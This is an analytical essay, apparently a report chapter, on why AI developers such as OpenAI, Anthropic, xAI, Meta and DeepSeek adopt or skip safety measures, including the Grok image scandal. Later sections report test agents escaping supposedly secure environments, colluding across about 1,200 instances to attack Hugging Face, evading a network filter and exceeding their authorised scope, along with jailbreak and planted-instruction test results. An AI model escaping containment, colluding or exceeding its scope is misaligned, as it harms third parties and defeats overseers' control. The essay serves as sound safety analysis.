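A policy that depends on rivals can also favor safety. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. Askell and colleagues cited this as a way to avoid a harmful race. In 2025, OpenAI's framework instead treated rivals' actions as a reason to lower safeguards.

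### The same race, different choices

Competitive pressure affects every developer, so it can explain why they all do less than they should, but it can't by itself explain why some do much less than others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete for many of the same customers, yet in July 2026 only two of the four had safeguards that withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

One reply is that developers don't all face the same pressure. When teams know only their own capability, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that weaker teams take fewer precautions because they need the shortcut more. That might fit xAI, which was catching up, but it fits Google poorly, because Google is among the richest companies in the world and already ran probes on Gemini that took little compute.

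Competition is a better explanation for the measures that all the leading companies gave up. Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their pledges to pause. A pause sets a company back more than almost any other measure, so competition should affect pauses first. The companies differ more on filters and governance, where following the leaders sets a company back much less.

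The pauses of 2026 are the strongest evidence that AI developers sometimes slow down despite competition. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found that its models had breached three organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

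On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training, and the company paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's rivals carried on, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

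A developer that always put its competitive position first would have released GPT-6.1. But withholding it may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was under investigation and preparing to sell shares. The pauses also followed public incidents and lasted only weeks. They show that a leading company can withstand a short delay, but they are weak evidence about whether it could withstand a year-long one. By December, Gray Swan was already publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

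People inside AI companies name competition as a cause. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield did so in 2019 while working at OpenAI. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

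Competitive pressure fits well with Anthropic's choice to admit evaluators on its own but wait for other companies before slowing down. Admitting evaluators barely weakens a company's competitive position, while slowing down weakens it a lot. But a company that had no intention of slowing down could make the same offer. It would get credit for admitting evaluators and could blame its rivals for its failure to slow down.

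Other leaders deny that the industry needs to move together. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had chosen on its own to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. If he is right, companies have more freedom than talk of a race suggests, but one delay by a company that was already behind the leading developers is weak evidence.

"The race" can therefore be both a real pressure and an excuse. Readers can tell which by looking at measures that give rivals almost no advantage, such as appointing a risk officer or publishing a model card on the day of release. Competition is a believable reason for a developer not to pause, given its policies and the race models, but it hardly explains why xAI publishes a model card late or Google DeepMind scores 12% on governance.

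## Beliefs about openness, acceleration and censorship

Some developers object to a safety measure because it takes away something they value for its own sake. That value is *V* in the decision rule, and a high enough *V* can keep a developer from using a measure even when the developer accepts the danger, trusts the measure and could easily pay for it. People in the industry defend three beliefs that lead to this kind of objection: that anyone should be able to download and change a model, that AI should advance as fast as possible, and that a model shouldn't decide what adults may read or say.

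### Openness

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open release in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He argued that publishing a model's weights lets more people benefit from AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought it made models safer, because outsiders can examine them and find faults, as programmers do with open-source software such as Linux. He expected large institutions to counter misuse by small attackers, because they can run better models on more computers. He wrote that keeping weights secret wouldn't stop hostile states for long, because spies could steal them.

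Mistral gave similar reasons when it released its first model in September 2023. It wanted to offer an alternative to an AI oligopoly, and it saw open development as a defence against censorship and bias. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives its owner only a temporary lead. He said that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff, and he called it a cultural act more than a commercial one. These reasons have little to do with safety, so they are not an argument against testing DeepSeek's models.

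The comparison with Linux is weakest for repairs. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, its maintainers publish a fix and most users want to install it. A criminal who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a version that refuses more requests, and can retrain the old one to refuse even less. Zuckerberg's point about large institutions also applies better to some dangers than others. A bank can use a strong model to find and fix holes in its software before an attacker finds them, but having more computers than a terrorist doesn't let a hospital make its patients immune to a new virus.

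Defenders of openness can answer that closed models are dangerous too. A few companies could abuse their control of the best AI, and nobody outside could check their claims. Downloadable models also let people who don't work at those companies do safety research, including much of the research on filtering training data. This is a good answer when an attacker could learn little more from a model than from a search engine, which was roughly the comparison Zuckerberg proposed in 2024. It becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

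### Acceleration

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. It holds that technology is the main source of wealth and health, that free markets produce more of it than planners do, and that AI could save many lives. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He concludes, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Andreessen lists "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names under which people have campaigned against technology.

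According to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, people consider the essay a manifesto for *effective accelerationism* (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022. The movement's founders describe civilisation as a physical process that tends to use more energy and grow more complex. They expect markets to adapt to the dangers of new technology better than any central authority could, so they distrust anyone who offers to direct its development.

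Precaution can kill people. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, which many countries abandoned or never built after a few frightening accidents. Some of them burned more coal instead, and coal pollution has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have.

But anyone who makes this argument has to count the deaths AI could cause as well as those it could prevent. Fortune (2023) asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". Both Fortune and 404 Media also complained that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since few people want to slow the use of AI in medicine. An accelerationist can reply that technology has a long record of saving lives, while an AI catastrophe is only a guess. That is a fair objection to a ban that lasts for decades, but the harm from a few weeks' delay is also a guess, and we can compare the two.

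Suppose a new model would save 50,000 lives a year. Delaying its release by eight weeks for more testing would lead to about 7,700 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the testing halved a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, it would save 5,000 lives on average, and the accelerationist would be right to skip it. If the chance of disaster were 2%, skipping the testing would be a mistake, because it would save 10,000 lives on average.

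These numbers are invented, and they assume that patients have nothing else to use while they wait. If existing models could save nine tenths of those people, about 770 would die because of the delay, and the testing would be worthwhile in both cases. Delaying one company's release therefore does much less harm than holding back the whole field. A filter that doesn't delay the release would cause no such deaths unless it blocked useful medical work.

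### Censorship

Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 and promised that its chatbot, Grok, would be "maximally truth-seeking", unlike rivals that he called "woke". He argues that adults are entitled to lawful speech and information, and that when a model refuses a request, its developer is deciding what a user may see. If the people deciding share a political outlook, the refusals will reflect it and affect hundreds of millions of users. Musk concludes that a model should refuse what the law forbids and little else.

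The complaint has some basis. Google's attempt to correct a bias in Gemini led the model to draw America's founders and German soldiers of the Second World War, falsely, as racially diverse. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024.

President Trump cited failures of this kind in his July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and don't favour what it calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. It applies only to government purchases, doesn't prohibit models from refusing to help with weapons, and lets sellers meet part of the standard by disclosing the instructions they give a model.

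Critics of the doctrine argue that no model is neutral. A developer chooses the training text, rewards some answers over others and writes the standing instructions, so removing refusals replaces one set of choices with another. Musk's supporters can reply that a developer can still limit its own influence by following the law and publishing its instructions. Disclosure helped in February 2025, when users found that Grok's published instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change, and that an xAI engineer blamed it on a new hire from OpenAI and said Musk had not been involved. That July, users noticed that Grok 4 often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. A company that objected only to developers imposing their politics would have checked for both problems before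 release.

The argument is also much weaker when a request threatens someone other than the user. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, doesn't favour any political party. xAI evidently agrees, since it trains Grok to refuse such requests and filters some of them.

### Which measures each doctrine excludes

A doctrine is a believable reason for leaving out a measure only if the two conflict.

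| Doctrine | Measures it rules out in principle | Measures it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Monitoring how people use downloaded copies; vetting users before they get access; keeping the weights secret | Dangerous-capability tests; published results; filtered training data; a safety framework; classifiers on the developer's own service |
| Acceleration | Pauses; thresholds that stop training; long tests that delay a release | Cheap classifiers; weight security; model cards; incident reports; tests that run alongside development |
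| Anti-censorship | Refusals on politics, offensive humour or lawful sexual content; hidden political instructions | Blocking help with weapons; blocking sexual images of children; dangerous-capability tests; weight security; model cards |

The first row gives a valid reason for Mistral not to meet some of the criteria in the Future of Life Institute's index, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek has no safety framework. A company can use a framework to set rules for when it will publish a model's weights and what it will test first. Open developers arguably need those rules more than closed ones do, because they can't take the weights back.

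The belief in acceleration is harder to link to a particular company. None of the large developers has adopted Andreessen's manifesto as policy. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in Mistral and xAI, but an investor's essay is poor evidence of why an engineer left out a filter. The belief best explains resistance to pauses and regulation. It doesn't explain a missing model card well, because a company can write one while it finishes the model.

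A developer that held all three beliefs would still not object to appointing a senior risk officer, protecting whistleblowers or testing its models for dangerous capabilities, as long as the tests were quick.

A developer can also hold one of these beliefs and reject another. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but its chatbot avoids subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Grok's text and image services have few limits on lawful content, but xAI does not publish the weights of its newest models.

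### Meta's changes of course

A developer that believes in openness can be expected to keep publishing its weights even when that stops being good for business. DeepSeek has mostly done so, continuing to release open-weight models after R1 made it famous in January 2025. Mistral has been less consistent. It launched Mistral Large, its best model at the time, in February 2024 without releasing the weights.

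Meta has changed direction twice. A year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the successor to its open Llama models, without publishing the weights. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

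In a new essay released with Glimmer, Zuckerberg again defended open source as the fairer way to develop AI and warned against concentrating control of superintelligence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute answered that neither Meta nor anyone else could control something so much smarter than people, and called for a pause. If Aguirre is right, giving everyone a copy of a superintelligence would not spread power to people.

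Principle can explain part of this record, since a company that publishes its safer models and withholds its more dangerous ones is following a consistent rule. Zuckerberg said in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop open-sourcing if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. He stated this exception before Meta wanted to sell a closed model.

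The commercial explanation fits more of the details. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that Meta, unlike closed developers, didn't depend on selling access to models, and that it wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's platform as it had relied on Apple's. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta gave its model away because it had come late and wanted to open up a market that others led. If they are right, Meta would probably close its models once it thought it could compete with the leaders directly, and return to open release where free models win it developers and goodwill.

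If Meta closed Spark because the model was dangerous, it should be able to point to a test on which Spark crossed a threshold and Glimmer didn't. Without such a result, self-interest is the more likely explanation, though both motives could easily have led to the same decision. Because Spark is closed, Meta can monitor how people use it and run classifiers on every request, so it can't use openness to justify leaving out either safeguard.

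### The Grok image affair

The anti-censorship doctrine had its hardest test in the winter of 2025–26, when Grok produced enormous numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. xAI had been loosening its rules for months. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on former employees and internal documents, reports that the company first told staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, and one worker on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. From the spring of 2025, the same worker often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

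Musk promoted these features publicly. In August he argued that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS to succeed. According to a source cited in Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". At a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Around then, three senior safety and model behaviour staff announced that they were leaving.

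Shortly before Christmas, Musk's social network X added a button for editing images. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports that it let users alter any picture on the platform. Users could also tag Grok under a stranger's photo, ask for a change, and get the result posted publicly. Adult performers may have started the trend by asking for pictures of themselves to use as advertising, but others quickly did the same to women who hadn't agreed to it.

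AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined about 20,000 of the images from the last week of December. More than half of those with people in them showed underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* notes that a Google model estimated the ages, so the 2% figure is rough. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, but no court has classified the images.

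xAI's own rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, but the company lacked ways to enforce them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one. He added that this slows answers, takes computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Other large developers had paid that price and placed strict limits on editing pictures of people. X did have a system that compared uploads with a database of known abuse images, but a newly generated picture has no match in a database.

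X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images, but the warnings didn't help. The staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its services each year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X never mentioned Grok in its three reports, and that it rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk in one of them.

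### What xAI changed, and where the cases stand

xAI's first response was to delete images, suspend accounts and blame users. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that critics called this insulting and ineffective, and some accused the company of charging for abuse.

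A week later X announced that it would stop users from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes where such images were illegal. PBS reported that the separate Grok Imagine app still produced explicit images, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make revealing pictures of real people in the Grok app. Reuters found that Grok sometimes complied even when the user said the person hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. On 22 January Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covered Grok's app, website and X account, rated the overall risk "Unacceptable".

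Several governments opened cases, and the main ones were still undecided in early December 2026.

| Authority | What it did | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Had gathered its evidence by October and was deciding whether X broke the law |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its Grok documents, then opened a case under the Digital Services Act in January | No decision |
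| Paris prosecutor | Searched X's offices on 3 February and summoned Musk, who didn't appear | Investigating judges took over in May |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies on 23 November | Before the courts |

Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. But Ofcom couldn't investigate the making of images in the standalone Grok app because of a gap in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots.

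The company, now called SpaceXAI, changed that app anyway. Ofcom said in October that SpaceXAI had blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, stopped people in Britain from making or viewing pornography with the app, and barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with British users. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July the company sued a user whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. After Virginia and Oregon sued, the company said it had strengthened its safeguards and that the people responsible had deliberately broken its rules.

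A European ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexually explicit pictures of identifiable people without their consent, took effect in December. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* traces the ban to the outrage over Grok.

### Doctrine, commerce or neglect

Musk's reported anger at restrictions is the best evidence that doctrine led xAI to leave safety measures unused. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, a former employee told The Verge that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" Grok because he more or less equated safety with censorship. When Ofcom opened its case, Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse for censorship. The company's later restrictions also fit this explanation, since it blocked images where the law forbade them and was slower to do so elsewhere. But the accounts of what Musk said in private come from anonymous sources, and following each country's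 law is also the cheapest way to comply.

However, the doctrine can't justify what Grok did. Refusing to alter a woman's photo for a stranger imposes no politics on her, since she hasn't asked the model for anything, and it protects her from him. Musk himself says Grok should refuse anything illegal. A company that sincerely followed that rule would want an especially good filter for sexual images of children.

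There is more documentary evidence for a commercial motive. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk repeatedly pressed staff in meetings to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talk to Grok. They also obtained the instructions for Ani, a flirtatious companion chatbot, which told it to act jealous and demand the user's complete devotion. Truth-seeking requires neither longer conversations nor a chatbot that behaves this way. Virginia alleges that the companies cut safeguards to gain users and revenue, according to Playtech's *Companiile lui Elon Musk, date în judecată din cauza imaginilor sexuale*.

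Daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first weeks of January than in the same part of December. This shows that the company gained from the attention, but not that it planned the scandal. French prosecutors suspect that it did, and Fortune (2026) reports that they told American authorities someone may have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. The suspicion remains unproven, and Musk has called the search and summons a "political attack" (Free Malaysia Today, *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*, 2026).

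xAI's rivals already had limits on such images, so xAI would have lost nothing to them by matching those limits. Competitive pressure in the strict sense therefore doesn't explain why it didn't. xAI was like the lone non-adopter in the prisoner's dilemma, who does well because everyone else is careful.

Neglect is the most likely explanation for the images of children. Few users want them, so the company had little to gain from allowing them, and it had no ideological reason to do so. xAI had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, and nobody at X seems to have had clear responsibility for what Grok posted. For the pictures of adults, the company had both ideological and commercial reasons to set fewer limits, and either might have been enough. Neither explains why X left Grok out of its risk reports, since including it would not have restricted anyone's speech or lost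 the company any users.

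## Weak safety organisation

A developer may leave a safety measure unused because nobody in the company can carry it out, even if the developer accepts the danger, trusts the measure, has the money for it and has no conflicting beliefs. *Safety capacity* is the staff, authority, tools, routines and institutional memory needed to carry out safety measures. It is a separate condition in the decision rule, so a company that lacks it leaves a measure unused even when the measure's benefits exceed its costs.

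| Part of safety capacity | What it consists of | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | People who can build classifiers, test for dangerous capabilities and interpret the results | Nobody does the work, or two people do all of it badly |
| Authority | Someone who can delay a release against the wishes of the people who want it | Staff find a danger and the company releases the model anyway |
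| Tools | Secure test environments, monitoring, sets of test questions | Every test starts from nothing |
| Routines | Fixed steps, each with a named owner and a deadline | A step happens only if somebody remembers it |
| Memory of past failures | Records of accidents and near misses that change what people do next | The company makes the same mistake again |

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with industrial disasters such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but that knowledge was scattered among many teams, and NASA had come to treat departures from its own safety rules as normal. Boeing, under business pressure, argued that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The two versions differed in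 ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, a traceable record of who is responsible for what, and critical reviews after near misses. They also want companies to tolerate "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. Their examples are all organisations that failed, so they can't show how many others had the same bad habits without failing. But they do show that technical knowledge isn't enough, since in most cases somebody already had it.

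### Unable or unwilling

A company can't create a safety team in the week before a launch, but over a year its managers decide how large the team is. A lack of safety staff can therefore fully explain an unused measure only in the short term. Over a longer period, a full explanation must also include why the company didn't build a larger team.

One reason a developer may lack a safety team is that the team is a fixed cost. In the invented example, a measure that rivals had also adopted cost the developer $5 million and was worth $10 million to it, a net gain of $5 million. If the developer first needs a team of 20 people at $1 million each per year, the team pays for itself only by carrying out more than four such measures a year. A developer that wants only one or two may reasonably decide not to hire anyone, and it will then lack all the other measures too, including cheap ones. If a company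 has gaps everywhere, even in measures that cost almost nothing and conflict with no doctrine, a weak safety organisation is a likely cause.

Hiring and budgets help show whether a company is unable or unwilling to use known safety measures. A company that is unable will advertise safety jobs that it struggles to fill, or pay outsiders for tests that its own staff can't run. One that is unwilling will expand its research staff while keeping the safety team the same size, and won't replace people who leave. Computing power matters as much as salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got it. OpenAI had hired the people, so the shortage of computing power resulted from a decision about priorities.

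### What studies of the industry found

Most research on safety capacity concerns ordinary AI work rather than frontier models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who build AI products. The studies' topics include fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety.

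The most common complaint was a lack of support from the organisation. More than 120 of the studies, about three quarters, mentioned that companies often gave safety work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams had too few people and had to fit their tests into product developers' timetables, so their checks were superficial. Leaders often resisted when staff asked for a delay.

Over 120 studies also found that people given the work often lacked the training for it. In one of them, developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each meant, then picked some to justify the model. In finance, hiring and healthcare, companies sometimes formally required fairness tests without assigning anyone who knew how to do them. This is one way a company can adopt a measure only on paper without anyone intending it.

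Deng and colleagues report that start-ups have more trouble with safety work than large companies do. Start-up founders and engineers may think the work is important, but they are trying to keep the company in business and have no dedicated team. This finding is plausible, but it is based on only six of the 161 studies.

The evidence has other limits. Most of it comes from interviews, with an average of 27 people per study, and employees seldom report having more money and time than they need. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. A start-up with 15 people also has little in common with xAI, which can raise billions of dollars. The review can't distinguish companies that are unable to adopt safety measures from those that are unwilling, because a team without support has usually been refused it by a manager who had the money.

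The review gives some reason for optimism. Since 2023, studies have more often found specialist jobs and regular procedures instead of one enthusiast working alone. Some companies now include good documentation in staff performance targets. Workers also say the prospect of regulation helps them get funding, sometimes before a law takes effect.

### xAI's safety staff

xAI is the clearest case of thin capacity at a frontier developer. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast the two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025 with the dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. With a team that small, one resignation removes a third or half of the staff.

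xAI could have afforded more. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) notes that a deal in March 2025 valued xAI and the social network X at $113 billion together. Thirty safety staff at a hypothetical $1 million each would have cost $30 million a year, or less than 0.03% of that.

The company then lost much of its safety leadership. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving in early December 2025, the same month X added the image-editing tools behind the Grok scandal. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that two co-founders and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, stayed on as an outside adviser, but an adviser can't run tests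 or delay a release.

A lawsuit gives one account of why the team stayed small. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued the company in June. He claims that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim proposed. According to Kim, Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

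If Kim is right, xAI had someone willing to do the work and a chief executive who wanted it done, but one manager between them could stop it. Other former staff blame Musk. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats an anonymous claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk deliberately pushed for fewer restrictions. Both accounts could be partly true, if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks but disliked refusals. Neither account comes from a neutral source, and no court has ruled on Kim's claims. He sued three days before SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to sell shares to the public, and a company has especially strong reason to settle just before such a sale. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, had announced Kim as its new president. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a former xAI engineer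 told the New York City Council in October about Grok's risks and his own dismissal, but that engineer was apparently Kim, not a second witness.

xAI's model cards are better evidence because anyone can check the dates. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described such a card as standard in the industry. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. xAI released Grok 4.20 to developers on 10 March 2026, according to AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) carries the date 7 April, four weeks later. For Grok 4.5 the delay was six days.

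A company learning a routine would show this pattern. The contents of xAI's model cards also improved, since the Grok 4.20 card covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. But xAI says in the Grok 4.5 card that the card's primary purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model, which is closer to a product description than a safety report.

After the image scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse and protect children. The Future of Life Institute still saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team in early June 2026, though xAI hadn't answered its survey. But by the summer, Grok 4.5 resisted biological jailbreaks much better than its predecessor in FAR.AI's expert-guided tests. If xAI could improve that much within months of starting to hire, it could probably have done so a year earlier. Weak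 safety capacity therefore explains the state of Grok's safeguards in 2025, but that weakness was mostly xAI's choice.

A company that neglects its safety team may find it harder to recruit safety engineers. An engineer with several job offers has little reason to join a company where colleagues say managers ignored them. If the neglect lasts long enough, the company can end up unable to build a safety team quickly.

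### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026 for its index, which didn't include Moonshot. All four companies have published some safety work, so they have some capacity for it.

DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes a filter on the company's service. The filter searches conversations for keywords and passes suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model to judge, much like Anthropic's later two-stage design. In the same month, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of free classifiers, one version of which checks an answer while the model is still writing it. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 includes automated attacks on the model and on other Chinese models. The institute credits Z.ai with some useful procedures for responding to incidents,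 and Alibaba with two layers of safety work, one in its Qwen team and one in its security department.

CAISI reported in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. AI agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

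CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but other researchers can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A more important limit is that CAISI tested the model's refusal training and not the filter on DeepSeek's website, because it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that at least one of DeepSeek's rivals had learned to do this training better.

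Chinese law helps explain where these companies put their effort. Since August 2023, generative AI services open to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that the state considers subversive. To check compliance under a 2024 technical standard, a developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Most of the standard's 31 listed risks concern politics, discrimination, business conduct and personal rights.

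To pass, a company needs staff who write test questions, software that runs them, and a routine for repeating the tests as the model changes. A test for biological weapons needs much the same things, plus a few biologists. Chinese developers therefore seem to have the general ability to test and filter, and they use it mainly for what the law requires. Official guidance from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. The Future of Life Institute criticized Z.ai and Alibaba for leaving the safety of very advanced AI entirely to the government, an approach it called "complete passivity".

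Developers need even less new ability to adopt a safety framework. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published one that other Chinese developers could adapt.

### Copying a model and copying a routine

Defenders of the newer companies can argue that capability spreads faster than safety. A fast follower can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' answers and test the result on a benchmark within hours. It can't copy a habit of reporting near misses, or the judgement of someone who has seen several launches go wrong, and no benchmark measures whether a safety officer could stop a release. For a while, even a well-meaning fast follower will therefore have a more capable model than its safety organisation can handle.

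A company with weak safety organisation can buy much of what it lacks. It can hire people from leading developers, as OpenAI did when it recruited its head of preparedness from Anthropic, and it can pay outside testers. It can also postpone the release of a model that it isn't ready to test.

Being new or short of money excuses weak safety organisation only for a time. Anthropic, founded in 2021, published its first safety policy about two and a half years later, with no earlier company's policy to copy. xAI and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023. xAI took about as long as Anthropic to produce a full framework, but DeepSeek still had none after three years. Z.ai, founded in 2019, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, so neither can plausibly claim to be too young or too poor to employ a risk officer.

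### When strong organisations fail

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that models under test had reached outside systems. These companies employ many of the field's best safety researchers, so a shortage of skilled people can't be the main explanation.

Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers those two companies, and a later issue of the Center's newsletter describes the test environments as "supposedly secure". At OpenAI, people relied on the agents being isolated without checking that they were. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. That much communication should have been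 easy to notice if someone had been assigned to look for it.

OpenAI was also slow to find out what had happened. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A wrong setting is an ordinary mistake, which a routine check before each test or a review of the logs afterwards is meant to catch. Anthropic evidently had no check that worked for about three months. Ownership may also have been unclear. When one organisation supplies a model and another runs the test, each can assume that the other has checked the settings. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outsiders,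 according to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Both companies paused some training. OpenAI also stopped internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls and said it would rewrite its safety rules. The fixes were incomplete, since another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions on 20 September.

These failures don't quite fit the definition of non-adoption, because the companies believed they had isolation and monitoring in place. They are closer to partial adoption, or to adoption only on paper. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations accept someone's assurance that a part is unlikely to fail and then stop thinking about it. A test environment's success in containing last year's models is weak evidence that it will contain this year's, for the same reason that the tanker was weak evidence about the MAX-8.

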